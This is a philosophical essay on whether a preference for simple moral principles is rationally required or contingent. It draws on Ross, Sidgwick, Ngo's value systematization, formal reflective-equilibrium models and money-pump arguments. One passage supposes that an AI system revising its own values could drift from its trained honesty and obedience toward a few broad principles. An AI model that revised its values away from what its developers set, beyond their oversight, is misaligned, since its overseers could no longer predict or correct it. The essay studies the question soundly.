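# Is a Preference for Simple Moral Principles Itself a Contingent Value?

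## What does it mean to prefer simple moral principles?

A moral principle is a general statement of what makes acts right or wrong, or outcomes better or worse. Some moral views rest on one such principle, others on half a dozen, and a few philosophers think that morality has no principles at all. People who prefer simple principles tend to favor views with few of them, and the preference shows most clearly when they keep a simple view that contradicts things they used to believe. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick had a strong preference for simplicity, holding that a philosopher "seeks unity of principle, and consistency of method", even if that means revising common sense, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010). W. D. Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, answered that a moral theory should above all fit the facts, and that simplicity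 matters less. Their disagreement raises the question of whether a rational person must side with Sidgwick, or whether wanting a simple morality is one more value that a person may hold or lack.

Suppose a schoolteacher, Ruth, values honesty when parents ask how a child is doing, fairness when she marks exams, loyalty when a friend is in trouble, and rescue when somebody is in danger. These are values because she treats each as worth wanting or respecting for its own sake. They are context-bound, meaning that each applies in certain kinds of situation, and she has never tried to connect them. A colleague then suggests replacing all four with the principle that she should always do whatever produces the most welfare (how well people's lives go), counting everybody equally. Ruth tries this on twenty cases she feels sure about, and in seventeen it gives the answer she already had. Lying to parents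 mostly leaves children worse off, unfair marking hurts the pupils who lose by it, and pulling a child out of a pond clearly increases welfare.

The other three resemble a case of Ross's. Ruth has promised to spend the evening with a friend who is due in court the next morning. Suppose good can be measured, and keeping the promise would do her friend 1,000 units of good, while spending the evening another way would do 1,001 units for a stranger to whom she has promised nothing. By the welfare principle, she should break the promise. Ruth thinks she should keep it, and Ross expected that everyone, on reflection, would think such a small gain doesn't justify breaking a promise.

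Fit is the extent to which a set of principles agrees with the judgments and values an agent already has. Michael Zhao calls it "goodness of fit" in *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?*. The welfare principle fits seventeen of Ruth's twenty judgments. Her four values fit all twenty, because the judgments came from them. Simplicity, which is roughly having few basic principles and few basic moral concepts, favours the single principle. Ruth's choice therefore depends on the weight she gives simplicity, meaning how much fit she will give up for a given gain in simplicity. If she gives it no weight, she keeps the four values. She also keeps them if she uses simplicity only to break ties, because seventeen does not tie with twenty. She switches to the single principle only if reducing four values to one principle is worth three lost judgments to her.

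### Ngo's two meta-values

Suppose Ruth does adopt the simpler principle. She dismisses three of her judgments as mistakes and keeps the other seventeen, but for new reasons. The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo described this process in *Value systematization* (2023). By his definition, an agent systematizes its values when it comes to treat its existing values as instances of others that are "simpler and more broadly-scoped". His clearest example is utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that maximizes welfare. In another of his examples, a person who values honesty for its own sake becomes a utilitarian, concludes that honesty matters only as a means, and starts lying whenever a lie is useful. Ruth would also come to value honesty only as a means, though nobody watching her in the seventeen ordinary cases would notice.

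Ngo modelled the idea on how beliefs change. Physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity, and in that kind of theorizing people trade simplicity against agreement with the data. Ruth has no data in that sense, so she trades simplicity against her attachment to the values she already has, which Ngo calls conservatism. He calls simplicity and conservatism "meta-values", or values about what one's values should be like. He thinks utilitarians care far more about simplicity than about conservatism, and therefore accept conclusions that other people refuse. Some systematizing broadens a value and requires giving up much less, as when a woman extends her concern from her family and neighbours to strangers abroad.

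A simpler value need not be a broader one, though it is in these examples. Ruth could simplify just as drastically by dropping honesty, fairness and rescue and keeping only loyalty. Ngo calls this general kind of narrowing value concretization, and one of his examples is a person who sets out to do good in general and ends up caring mainly about one cause. Someone who only wanted few values would be as content with loyalty alone as with welfare alone. Sidgwick wanted few principles that still cover nearly everything, which is much harder to achieve.

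### Simple by what measure?

*Simplicity (in scientific theories)* (Sober, 1998) separates the question of what makes one hypothesis simpler than another from the questions of why the difference should matter and how much. In ethics, even the first question is hard to answer.

The number of principles in a moral theory depends partly on how they are grouped, so the obvious way to measure simplicity, counting principles, is unreliable. Ross thought that several features of an act can each create a prima facie duty, which holds unless a more pressing duty outweighs it. His 1930 list has seven such duties: keeping promises, repairing wrongs one has done, gratitude, justice (by which he meant happiness in proportion to merit), beneficence, self-improvement, and not injuring others. A few pages later he argues that justice, beneficence and self-improvement all fall under one general duty to produce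 as much good as possible. This reduces the list to five, which is also the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's count, without changing his judgment of any act. Joining the five with the word "and" would leave only one principle, but nobody would think this made the morality simpler.

Counting basic concepts avoids that problem, because joining two principles into one doesn't change the number of concepts. It can also rank theories very differently. Thomas Hurka (2014), in *common themes*, describes how the school of philosophers that included Sidgwick and Ross analysed rich moral concepts such as courage and generosity, which both describe and evaluate, into a few thin ones such as "good". By this count, Ross's theory, with its five duties, needs hardly more basic moral concepts than utilitarianism does.

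But simplifying a theory in one respect can complicate it in another. To bring justice under the duty to produce good, Ross had to recognise a fourth good besides virtue, knowledge and pleasure. This was the proportioning of happiness to virtue, which he held does not reduce to the other three. He ended with fewer duties but one more kind of good. Scientific theories can involve the same trade-off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* distinguishes elegance, which concerns the number and conciseness of a theory's basic principles, from parsimony, which concerns how many kinds of thing the theory postulates, and says the two typically conflict. For example, astronomers who postulated Neptune added an unseen planet but could leave the laws of celestial mechanics uncomplicated.

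Simplicity can also be measured by length, the number of words or symbols needed to write out the whole view. Most philosophers accept that two situations cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. If so, and if any acts are right or wrong at all, there is a true generalization that pairs every possible situation with its moral verdict. Both earlier counts would rate this generalization as simple, because it is one statement and needs only the concept of rightness, but it is so long that no library could hold it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) reports that both sides in the debate about moral principles deny that it is a principle, partly because so much of it is irrelevant and partly because it explains nothing.

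Length is also a flawed measure of simplicity because it depends on vocabulary. "Maximize welfare" is enough for a reader who already knows what welfare is, but another reader may need a long explanation. Ngo similarly argues that we should judge how simple a value is for any agent by the concepts that agent already uses to predict the world. For example, he says "doing what God wants" would be a bizarre thing to value for someone who believes in no gods.

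A simple principle is not necessarily easy to use. Philosophers distinguish principles that explain why acts are right ("standards") from principles that people can follow in daily life ("guides"). "Buy low and sell high" is a short standard for successful investing, but it is a poor guide because it doesn't tell investors when prices are low or high. Most utilitarians hold a similar view of maximizing welfare, which they think explains why acts are right but is often a poor guide to everyday decisions.

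### From one principle to none

Although the measures conflict, they give a usable scale of simplicity. Classical utilitarianism, which treats pleasure as the only good, is at the simple end. Zhao puts Kant's ethics beside it because Kant also worked from a single principle, the categorical imperative (in its best-known version, act only on maxims that you could will as a universal law). T. M. Scanlon's contractualism is slightly less simple. Its one principle is that an act is wrong if any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject would forbid it. Scanlon meant this only as an account of what people owe to one another, so any other part of morality needs separate treatment.

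Ross's view is complex partly because it contains many duties, and partly because it has no rule that settles every conflict between them. He offered some rough guidance, for example that not harming people is usually more binding than helping them. Beyond that, one studies the situation until one forms an opinion about which duty is more pressing, much as one judges the beauty of a poem as a whole, and Ross held that this opinion never amounts to knowledge. A complete written version of his ethics would have to cover every sort of conflict, and it is hard to see how it could ever be finished. Ross had a fair reply to this complaint, which is that the single principle of his main target, G. E. Moore, is also less simple than it looks. Moore recognised only the duty to produce the most good, but he counted several different things as good, so a follower of Moore who has to choose between more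 knowledge and more pleasure also has only an opinion to go on.

Particularists are at the complex end. Väyrynen writes in *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism* that they all oppose giving principles a fundamental or important role in morality. Jonathan Dancy, the best known of them, argues that a consideration can count in favour of an act in one context and against it in another. For example, the fact that a remark would be funny may be a reason to make it, a reason to keep quiet, or no reason either way. Some particularists hold that there are no moral principles. Others hold that every moral truth has a principle that explains it, but that no finite set of principles explains them all.

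If we measured simplicity by counting principles, a particularist who accepts none would have the simplest possible morality. Description length instead ranks her morality as complex. Selim Berker, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, contends that particularists must deny that any finite formula determines a verdict from the reasons present in a situation. If he is right, no finite statement of the particularist's morality could replace case-by-case judgment.

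A person's place on this scale doesn't show how much weight she gives to simplicity. Ross warned against "a hastily reached simplicity", but he added that if further reflection found a perfect logical basis for his list of duties, so much the better, so he did care about simplicity a little. Someone who cares about it a great deal could still accept several principles if every simpler view fitted her judgments badly enough.

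### What "contingent" could mean

Moral philosophers who give simplicity heavy weight seldom explain why, and Zhao observes that some of them find it obvious that one should. A commenter on Ngo's post, who did not find it obvious, asked why someone who values three things for their own sake would rewrite themselves to care about a fourth merely because it generates the three. The commenter argued that someone would do this only if the drive to systematize were "itself a value", and a strong one. Ngo replied that unsystematized values leave too many cases undefined, and that a capable mind would tend to fix the parts of its thinking that make no sense.

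Calling the preference contingent may mean that rationality does not require it, so an agent could lack it without making a mistake. It may also mean that agents differ in how strongly they hold it, or that a different upbringing (for a machine, different training) would have made it stronger or weaker. Inferring one of these claims from another is an easy mistake to make.

Sidgwick and Ross plainly differed over simplicity, but we can't infer from that alone what rationality requires, because people also differ when one side is simply wrong. After five reds in a row at roulette, some gamblers believe that black is due, while others know that each spin of a fair wheel is independent of earlier spins. The belief that black is due is an error, even though not all gamblers hold it and a statistics course can change their minds. If giving weight to simplicity were like understanding the wheel,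 Ross and everyone who sided with him would also have been in error. Universal agreement wouldn't show what rationality requires either. Nearly all humans like sweet food, and a person who didn't would be unusual without being irrational.

In the strict sense, a preference is contingent if rationality does not require it. Differences between people are only indirect evidence of this. If careful people still disagreed about simplicity after years of thought, it would be somewhat harder, though not impossible, to believe that half of them had made a mistake.

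Whether Ross could have been mistaken also depends on whether there are moral truths. Moral realism, in Zhao's broad sense, is the view that there are, and it includes views on which those truths depend on human minds. Anti-realists deny that there are any. Among them, error theorists think that moral claims are meant to state facts but always fail, because they presuppose something false, while non-cognitivists think that a person who calls lying wrong is expressing an attitude such as disapproval, not describing a moral fact. A realist can ask whether the simplicity of a moral principle is a sign that it is true, as a physicist might ask about a simple hypothesis. An anti-realist needs some other reason to care about simplicity, or may have to admit that the preference is a matter of taste. Bourget and Chalmers polled 1,785 English-speaking philosophers in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*,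 and Carini, in *Most Philosophers Believe in Objective Morality*, gives the result as 62 percent accepting or leaning toward realism and 26 percent toward anti-realism.

The answer matters for predicting what an AI system would do if it examined and revised its own values. Developers train AI assistants to be honest, obedient and kind in many separate situations, and a system with values of that sort could one day face Ruth's choice. If rationality requires a preference for simple principles, forecasters can expect any sufficiently rational system to move toward a few broad ones, however its developers trained it, and can start worrying about the three cases in twenty. If rationality doesn't require this preference, forecasters have to find out how much weight the particular system gives to simplicity, and two systems that behave alike today might revise their values in quite different directions.

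## How much does the weight on simplicity change the result?

People who agree about every particular case can still end up with different moralities if they weigh simplicity differently. Suppose four teachers at Ruth's school discuss twelve cases and agree on every one, judging the act wrong in eight and fine in four. They then come up with four theories to explain these judgments.

A list with one entry per case fits all twelve judgments because it only records them. Three principles (don't lie, don't injure anyone, help when it requires little sacrifice) fit eleven. The exception is a lie that keeps a birthday party secret, which the principles forbid but the teachers think is fine. The principle of maximizing welfare allows the birthday lie but gets three other cases wrong, where a lie or an injury would do slightly more good than harm but the teachers still think it would be wrong. The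 theory that everything is permitted needs no principles, but it conflicts with all eight judgments that an act is wrong.

We can score each theory by adding the number of judgments it conflicts with (its misfits) to w times its number of principles. The theory with the lowest score wins. The weight on simplicity, w, is the number of judgments a teacher would give up to have one principle fewer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, a principle has to cover more than one case, so the entries on the list aren't strictly principles, but we count each one as a principle when scoring.

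| Theory | Principles | Misfits | Score | Wins when w is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve-entry list | 12 | 0 | 12w | below 1/9 |
| Three principles | 3 | 1 | 1 + 3w | between 1/9 and 1 |
| Maximize welfare | 1 | 3 | 3 + w | between 1 and 5 |
| Everything is permitted | 0 | 8 | 8 | above 5 |

Replacing the list with three principles removes nine entries and gives up one judgment, so it is worthwhile if w is above 1/9. Going from three principles to one removes two principles and gives up two more judgments, which is worthwhile if w is above 1. Dropping the last principle gives up another five judgments, which is worthwhile only if w is above 5. If the teachers' weights are 0.05, 0.5, 1.5 and 6, each adopts a different theory, even though they started out agreeing about everything and none made an arithmetic mistake.

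With a weight of 6 on simplicity, the teacher ends up with no moral principles at all. Most people who strongly prefer simple principles, including utilitarians, would refuse to go that far, so their weight on simplicity must have an upper limit too.

The thresholds, like the length of Ross's list, also depend on how one groups the principles. Suppose someone splits "don't injure anyone" into one principle about bodies and another about feelings, without changing any verdict. The three-principle theory now has four principles and scores 1 + 4w, so it loses to welfare once w passes 2/3 instead of 1. A teacher whose weight is 0.8 would switch to utilitarianism only because the principle was split.

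### A formal model

The teachers' judgments stay fixed while they compare theories. In practice, people also revise their judgments to suit a theory they like, then adjust the theory, and repeat until the two agree. Philosophers call this method reflective equilibrium, and its best-known versions come from Nelson Goodman and John Rawls. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) turned it into a computer model in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*.

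Their agent considers a fixed pool of sentences about some topic and their negations. She knows which sentences imply which others. Her commitments are the sentences she currently accepts, and her theory is a set of sentences from the same pool that serve as principles. The model scores the two together on three measures, each with a maximum of 1.

Account is the extent to which the theory implies her current commitments and nothing else. Each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply adds 1 penalty point, and each implication of the theory that she hasn't accepted adds 0.3. The score is 1 − (penalty/n)², where n is the number of sentences in the pool, not counting negations. Because the penalty is squared, each additional misfit lowers the score more than the same misfit would have earlier.

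Systematicity is higher for theories with few principles and many implications. It equals 1 − ((principles − 1)/implications)², so any theory with a single principle scores the maximum of 1. Joining several principles with "and" doesn't raise the score unless the joined sentence is already in the pool.

Faithfulness is the extent to which she still holds her initial commitments. Each one she drops or reverses adds 1 penalty point, and new commitments add none. The formula is otherwise the same as the one for account.

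Fit, as the previous section used the term, therefore divides into two measures. Account is fit with her current judgments, and faithfulness, which is close to Ngo's conservatism, is fit with her initial judgments. The overall score is a weighted sum of account, faithfulness and systematicity. In their main examples, Beisbart and colleagues gave account a weight of 0.35, systematicity 0.55 and faithfulness 0.10.

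One of those examples resembles Ruth's problem. The pool has seven sentences, and the agent begins with five commitments. One general sentence implies four of them. The only general sentence that implies the fifth contradicts two of the others, so the agent adopts the first general sentence as her sole principle. She can then deal with the fifth commitment in three ways. She can drop it, which reduces faithfulness. She can keep it as an exception that her theory doesn't explain, which reduces account. Or she can make it a second principle, which reduces systematicity.

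By the model's formulas, each of these three options lowers one measure by (1/7)², or 1/49, and leaves the other two at their maximum. The total loss is therefore 1/49 of that measure's weight, and no other combination of theory and commitments does better than the option with the smallest loss. Since faithfulness has the smallest weight, she drops the fifth commitment, as the published simulation also found. Given the same starting judgments and the same logic connecting them, she would add a principle, roughly as Ross did, if systematicity had the smallest weight, and she would keep the odd judgment with no principle behind it if account did.

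In another example, an agent starts with five commitments, none of which implies another, and ends up losing one. She first adopts two principles, a general sentence and one of the original commitments itself. She then removes that commitment from her theory, because having one principle instead of two gains more in systematicity than it loses in account. The theory no longer implies the commitment, so she stops believing it. A rival general sentence, which contradicts the one she adopted, leads to an equally good final state, and the computer chooses between them at random. Two agents with the same judgments and the same weights can therefore end up with contradictory principles.

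Beisbart and colleagues showed that somewhat different weights gave the same results in their examples, but they didn't claim that their weights were correct. They described several views about who or what should set the weights. Certain weights might be part of what reflective equilibrium is, the right weights might vary with the topic, or each agent might choose her own. They noted that if agents choose, the method covers more of the ways people really change their minds, but its advice becomes less specific and may look arbitrary. They also pointed out that we can't settle the old complaint that reflective equilibrium is too conservative without specifying the weight on faithfulness.

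### What happens when the weights vary

Freivogel and Cacean (2024) tested the model on a much larger scale in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*. Their *Introduction* describes 576,000 set-ups, which combined random starting commitments and random webs of implication with 36 settings of the weights, each weight ranging from 0.1 to 0.8. They also tried linear versions of the model, in which every misfit adds the same penalty, as in the teachers' scoring. They did so because they saw no stated reason why the original model used squares.

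The chapter *Extreme Values for Account, Systematicity, and Faithfulness* reports that single-principle theories appeared in 73 percent of the best-scoring states in the original version and 88 percent in the linear one. The share rose as systematicity gained weight. It also rose as account lost weight, because an agent who cares little about matching her commitments can choose a simple theory whether or not it fits them. These percentages are weak evidence about real moral views. The webs of implication were random, and Freivogel and Cacean suspect that the measure of systematicity is partly responsible, because a single principle that implies almost nothing gets the same top score as one that covers the whole topic.

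The same flaw helps explain some odd results in the appendix *Trivial Endpoints*, where the agent finishes with a single principle and a single commitment, as Ruth would if she kept loyalty and forgot about honesty, fairness and rescue. About 8 percent of the best-scoring states in the linear version were like this, compared with about 1 percent in the original. Within the linear version, they were more common when systematicity had a high weight and faithfulness a low one.

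In the linear version, a tiny change in the weights can also change the result completely. Freivogel and Cacean prove in *The Tipping Line of Linear Model Variants* that if account outweighs faithfulness even slightly, the agent's commitments in every best-scoring state match her theory exactly. If faithfulness outweighs account, she keeps every commitment she began with. About 45 percent of the random starting points contained a hidden contradiction, which such an agent never removes because she would have to give up a commitment. In the original version, the results change gradually as the weights change.

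Faithfulness is indispensable at any setting. Freivogel and Cacean left out weights of zero because, if faithfulness has no weight, every single-principle theory gets a perfect score as long as the agent believes all of its implications and nothing else, wherever she started. A person who cared only about simplicity and about agreeing with her own theory could adopt any principle and adjust her judgments to match. At least in this model, only the agent's attachment to the judgments she already has ties the search for simple principles to anything in particular.

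Even with the weights fixed, the agent may not reach the best available state. *Global Optima and Fixed Points* reports that in the original version, 76 percent of the states where agents stopped were best-scoring. The agent alternates between revising her theory and revising her commitments, so she can stop at a state that neither revision alone would improve, even though changing both at once would.

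### Why the order matters

A theory can also gain an advantage by being accepted first. In 2011 the computer engineer Wei Dai suggested that, as a rule of thumb, when most of people's related intuitions fit a pattern, they treat the exceptions as errors and replace them with what the pattern implies. He thought this works well for judging size. If someone's guesses about which of two shapes is bigger mostly agree with the shapes' actual areas, it makes sense to correct the guesses that don't. In ethics the same rule would mean that accepting a theory weakens the intuitions that count against it.

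Suppose Clara, the teacher with a weight of 1.5, adopts the welfare principle, which scores 4.5 against 5.5 for the three principles. Over the next few years, the three judgments that conflict with it fade, and she can no longer see what was wrong with those useful lies. Then she reads Ross and decides that simplicity matters less than she thought, and her weight falls to 0.2. With her original twelve judgments, she would now prefer the three principles, which would score 1.6 against 3.2 for welfare. But welfare no longer conflicts with any judgment she still has, so it scores 0.2, while the three principles still score 1.6 because they forbid the birthday lie. She therefore remains a utilitarian, although her present weight would never have led her to that view from her original judgments, and she won't find anything wrong by going through the scores again.

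Two teachers who start with the same judgments and the same weight on simplicity can also end up with different principles if they read about them in a different order. Suppose both have a weight of 0.5 and start from the twelve-entry list, which scores 6 at that weight. One reads about the welfare principle first. It scores 3.5, so she adopts it, and her three conflicting judgments fade. By the time she reads about the three principles, which score 2.5, the welfare principle scores only 0.5, so she keeps it. The other teacher reads about the three principles first and adopts them, and her tolerance for birthday lies fades. The three principles then score 1.5, so she keeps them when she later reads about the welfare principle, which still scores 3.5.

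Dai offered a similar explanation of why some people who reason carefully about ethics become utilitarians while others become egoists, who hold that morality means serving one's own interests. They may have started with somewhat different intuitions, or with the same ones and accepted the first theory that fitted well enough, which then changed their intuitions so that they rejected other theories. He found it suspicious that one rule of thumb could lead to such different conclusions, and became wary of adopting any moral theory that might permanently change his intuitions.

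Dai conjectured this without experimental support, and intuitions may not fade much, because people who profess a simple theory often go on reacting much as they did before. For the example to work, though, Clara's three judgments need to lose only a little more than half their strength. If each keeps a fraction s of its former strength and her weight on simplicity is 0.2, welfare scores 3s + 0.2, which stays below 1.6 as long as s is under about 0.47. If s is higher, she changes her mind and her early enthusiasm for welfare has no lasting effect.

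Beisbart and colleagues' model partly guards against this, because it always measures faithfulness against the commitments the agent began with. An agent who followed it would keep counting her original judgments long after she stopped finding them compelling. Whether that is wise depends on why the judgments faded. She is better off without them if they were errors, like a wrong guess about which shape is bigger. But if they faded only because she had accepted a theory that conflicts with them, the fact that she no longer holds them is not evidence for the theory.

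Discussion with other people may not remove these differences. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a separate model to find out when a whole community would come to share an equilibrium. The community rarely settled on even a small number of equilibria, although the model ensured that each member reached one and put many constraints on how members deliberated. To predict where a person's or an AI system's reflection will end, we would therefore need to know the history of that reflection as well as the starting judgments and the weight on simplicity.

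### What could fix the weight?

Statisticians face a similar choice between simplicity and fit, and they have principled ways of making it. Suppose Ruth wants to predict exam marks from hours of study and has records for twelve pupils. A straight line misses most of the points slightly. A curve with twelve adjustable numbers can pass through every point, just as the twelve-entry list fits every judgment, but it will probably swing wildly between them and give an absurd prediction for a thirteenth pupil.

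In the early 1970s, the statistician Hirotugu Akaike worked out how much to penalize a model for each adjustable number. By his criterion, known as AIC, an extra number is worth including only if it raises the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the data by more than 1. This threshold comes from the effect of extra numbers on prediction, not from a preference for simple models. An extra number lets a model fit accidents in the data that won't recur, so it fits the old data better than it will fit new data. Akaike showed that in large samples, for a model that is roughly right, the difference in log probability averages about 1 for each adjustable number. The Bayesian information criterion, which is designed to pick out the most probable model instead of the best predictor, penalizes each number more than AIC does once there are eight or more data points. Statisticians can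 argue about which aim to adopt, but the aim they choose determines the penalty.

Ruth can test her line against the thirteenth pupil's exam mark, but a thirteenth moral case gives Clara only another judgment of her own. The analogy with physics in *Value systematization* fails here because Clara can revise her judgments to suit a theory, which physicists can't do with their data.

Choosing the w that best predicts her own future judgments would be respectable psychology and might give her a definite number, but she wants to know which judgments to keep. A theory that accurately predicts her prejudices would not give her a reason to keep them. If Dai was right, the test would also be unfair, because the theory she accepts helps produce the judgments she would use to test it.

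Something else might fix the weight in ethics. Consistency would help if holding several unconnected values, as Ruth does, eventually led a person to contradict herself. Moral truth might fix the weight if there is any and it is simple, because a judgment that doesn't fit could then be an error, like a stray data point. The practice of giving reasons might also fix it if nobody can justify a judgment without committing herself to a general principle. If none of these does, one weight might still be more useful than another for some purpose, or the choice might be a matter of taste.

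None of these arguments would settle the disagreement among the four teachers just by proving that everyone must give simplicity some weight. That would leave all four theories open to a rational person, including the twelve-entry list, which ranks first at any weight below 1/9. To rule out the list, an argument would have to show that w must be at least 1/9. To decide between Clara's utilitarianism and the three principles, it would have to show whether w should be above or below 1.

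## Does consistency require simple principles?

Suppose the friend who is due in court also teaches at Ruth's school, and asks Ruth to tell the head teacher that she has flu. Loyalty favours the lie, honesty opposes it, and Ruth has no principle for deciding between them. If holding several unconnected values eventually made people contradict themselves, she would have a reason to adopt a single principle however little she cared about simplicity. (An anti-realist might ask why she should be consistent at all, but assume for now that she should.)

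The standard account of consistent preferences comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who proved a theorem in the 1940s about preferences between gambles. An outcome is a description of the world that includes everything the agent cares about, and a gamble gives each outcome a probability. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, lists four conditions, which in plain words are:

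- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, she finds A at least as good as C.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C.
- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between A and C is worse than B.

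Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent meets conditions like these, there is a way to give every outcome a number, called its utility, so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. (The average counts each outcome in proportion to its probability.)

The utilities come from the agent's own preferences. In the case borrowed from Ross, Ruth most prefers to keep her promise to her friend, then to do slightly more good for a stranger, and least prefers that nobody gets anything. Suppose the best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst has a utility of 0. If she thinks a 90 percent chance of the best and a 10 percent chance of the worst is exactly as good as helping the stranger for certain, then helping the stranger has a utility of 0.9. The theorem allows helping the stranger to have less utility than keeping the promise even though it produces more welfare.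 Utilitarians often use "utility" to mean welfare, which makes the theorem sound closer to their view than it is.

The four conditions don't limit how complicated an agent's utilities can be. An agent could be consistent whether it calculated each outcome's utility by adding up everyone's welfare or gave each outcome a separate number, with no formula connecting them. The teacher who thinks that everything is permitted could also be consistent, by giving every outcome the same utility.

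### Paying for what you already have

Gustafsson defends the conditions with money pumps, which are schemes for exploiting agents who violate them. In his opening example, a newly hired professor in 1955 can have a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. He would give up $500 for a better title, but not $1,000. He therefore prefers full to associate, associate to assistant, and assistant to full. The dean starts him with the full professorship and charges him $20 for each swap, first to the assistant post, then to the associate post, and then back to the full professorship. The professor ends up with his original contract and has lost $60.

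Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, argue that foresight doesn't protect people with circular preferences from losing money this way. In Gustafsson's version, the dean tells the professor about every offer in advance. The professor can pay $20 now to be left alone with his full professorship. If he refuses, the dean will offer him the associate post in exchange for it, and if he refuses that, the assistant post. Working backwards, the professor knows he would accept the assistant post at the last step, because he prefers it to the full professorship. So at the step before, he would accept the associate post, because he prefers it to the assistant one. Refusing to pay would therefore leave him an associate professor, and he would rather be a full professor with $20 less. So he pays to keep a post he could have kept for free by refusing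 every offer. By adding more rounds, Gustafsson raises the professor's total payment to over $1,000,000.

The argument assumes that a rational choice depends only on what can still happen. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that this assumption rules out looking at the final outcome and committing to a plan, as the professor could do by resolving to refuse every offer. Gustafsson thinks such resolutions have their own problems. If the objection succeeds, consistency requires less than he claims, which does not help anyone derive simple principles from it.

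Money pumps also support some of the four conditions better than others. *The Extended Money Pump Argument* (Mongin 2012) points out that the classic argument covers only circles of strict preference. Someone who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but prefers three to one, violates transitivity without having such a circle. Gustafsson gives further pumps for such cases and for independence, but for continuity he finds only what is "almost a money-pump argument".

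Even if all these arguments work, they don't tell the professor how to repair his preferences. His trouble does come from having two values, prestige and money, with no settled rate of exchange between them. But he can break the circle by reversing any one of his three preferences:

| Preference he reverses | New ranking |
|---|---|
| Assistant over full | Full, associate, assistant |
| Full over associate | Associate, assistant, full |
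| Associate over assistant | Assistant, full, associate |

The first ranking makes sense if each step up in title is worth the same amount to the professor, say $600. The other two require a separate value for each step. For example, the third ranking follows if becoming a full professor is worth $700 to him but moving from assistant to associate is worth only $100. The dean can't exploit any of the three. If the professor chose the first because it needs only one number, he would be using simplicity to choose among equally consistent rankings.

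### Most consistent rankings are not simple

Suppose Ruth wants to rank twenty ways her week might go from best to worst, without ties. There are 20 × 19 × 18 × … × 1 possible rankings, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. None is circular, because each outcome has one place in a single line. She can also give any ranking a utility function, such as 20 for the best outcome, 19 for the next, and so on down to 1 for the worst. If she judges gambles by their average utility, she meets all four conditions whichever ranking she picks.

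Very few of these rankings have short descriptions. A 20-bit description is a string of 20 digits, each a zero or a one, and holds about as much information as four random letters. There are 2,097,151 strings of 20 bits or fewer, counting the empty one, and in any given code each string describes at most one ranking. So fewer than one ranking in a trillion can have a description that short, and more than half need at least 60 bits. A different code can give Ruth's favourite ranking a shorter description, but it can't increase the number of short descriptions available.

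This count doesn't show which rankings agents are likely to have, because agents don't get their values at random. If one of the twenty weeks includes a child's rescue from a pond and another is the same except that the child drowns, half of the rankings place the week with the drowning higher. Evolution, upbringing or training might strongly favour simple rankings, even though consistency doesn't.

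We already accept that tastes can be consistent without following a simple principle. Ngo writes in *Value systematization* that people rarely feel the urge to systematize their taste in food. A diner who ranks twenty dishes in an order that nobody could summarize is as consistent as one who ranks them by sweetness.

A utilitarian could try to make consistency rule out more preferences by restricting what counts as a separate outcome. Some restriction is necessary, because otherwise the professor could explain away any apparent circle in his preferences by treating "full professor after turning down an associate post" as a different outcome from "full professor". Gustafsson's rule is that two outcomes count as the same if and only if rationality requires everyone to be indifferent between them. The utilitarian might claim that rationality requires Ruth to be indifferent between two outcomes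 with equal welfare, even if she breaks a promise in one of them. Her preference for keeping the promise would then be irrational. But this argument depends on the claim that promises don't matter in themselves, which is what she and the utilitarian disagree about.

### When two values conflict

Ruth's problem with the flu story is that her preferences violate completeness, not that they are circular. She neither prefers one option nor is indifferent between the two, which Gustafsson calls a preferential gap. If she were indifferent, a small bonus would settle the matter, and she would lie if her friend promised to bring her a cake. Gustafsson also has a money pump for gaps, but by his own lists it needs ten assumptions, compared with six for the one against circular preferences.

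Ngo's main defence of systematization relies on gaps of this kind. The commenter who saw no reason for an agent with values X, Y and Z to start caring about a simple generator W allowed that the agent might use W as a shortcut, while checking now and then that W still served X, Y and Z. Ngo agreed that this could happen in an agent with a perfect understanding of the world. Such an agent might love only Alice and Bob, and work to improve the whole economy for their sake without coming to love everyone else. But he thought real agents understand their own values less well. Before Darwin, people had a muddled concept of how organisms fit their environments, and the theory of evolution changed that concept instead of just summarizing it. Similarly, Ngo thought someone who values honesty may have no answer to what counts as lying until she systematizes her values.

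His example of the muddle is the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone intervenes. People who follow moral rules tend to say that it's right to pull a lever that diverts the trolley towards one person, and wrong to push someone onto the tracks to stop it. They also say that using a lever rather than bare hands makes no moral difference. These three judgments conflict only if nothing else separates the two cases. Someone who holds all three could become consistent by deciding that hands and levers do differ morally, that pushing is wrong because it uses the victim's body as a brake, or that pushing is fine. Only the last would take her towards utilitarianism.

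Ngo is right that a mind with gaps has something to fix, at least if rationality requires completeness. But readers who replied to him suggested three ways to fix it that don't involve replacing many values with one.

The commenter suggested adding the values together. Suppose the lie about flu loses 5 points on Ruth's honesty scale and gains 6 on her loyalty scale. The total is positive, so she lies. If she has a number for every outcome on both scales and judges gambles by their average total, she meets all four conditions. But she has kept both values and added an exchange rate between them, so her morality is slightly more complex than before.

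Ngo called this a wrong model of people who follow moral rules, because the whole point of following such rules is to reject that kind of maximizing. He has a point about people who would never kill for any benefit or accept the slightest risk of killing. No finite number of points can represent that attitude, which violates continuity. But money-pump arguments support continuity least well of all the conditions, and a rule-follower who would accept a one-in-a-billion risk of killing need not violate it.

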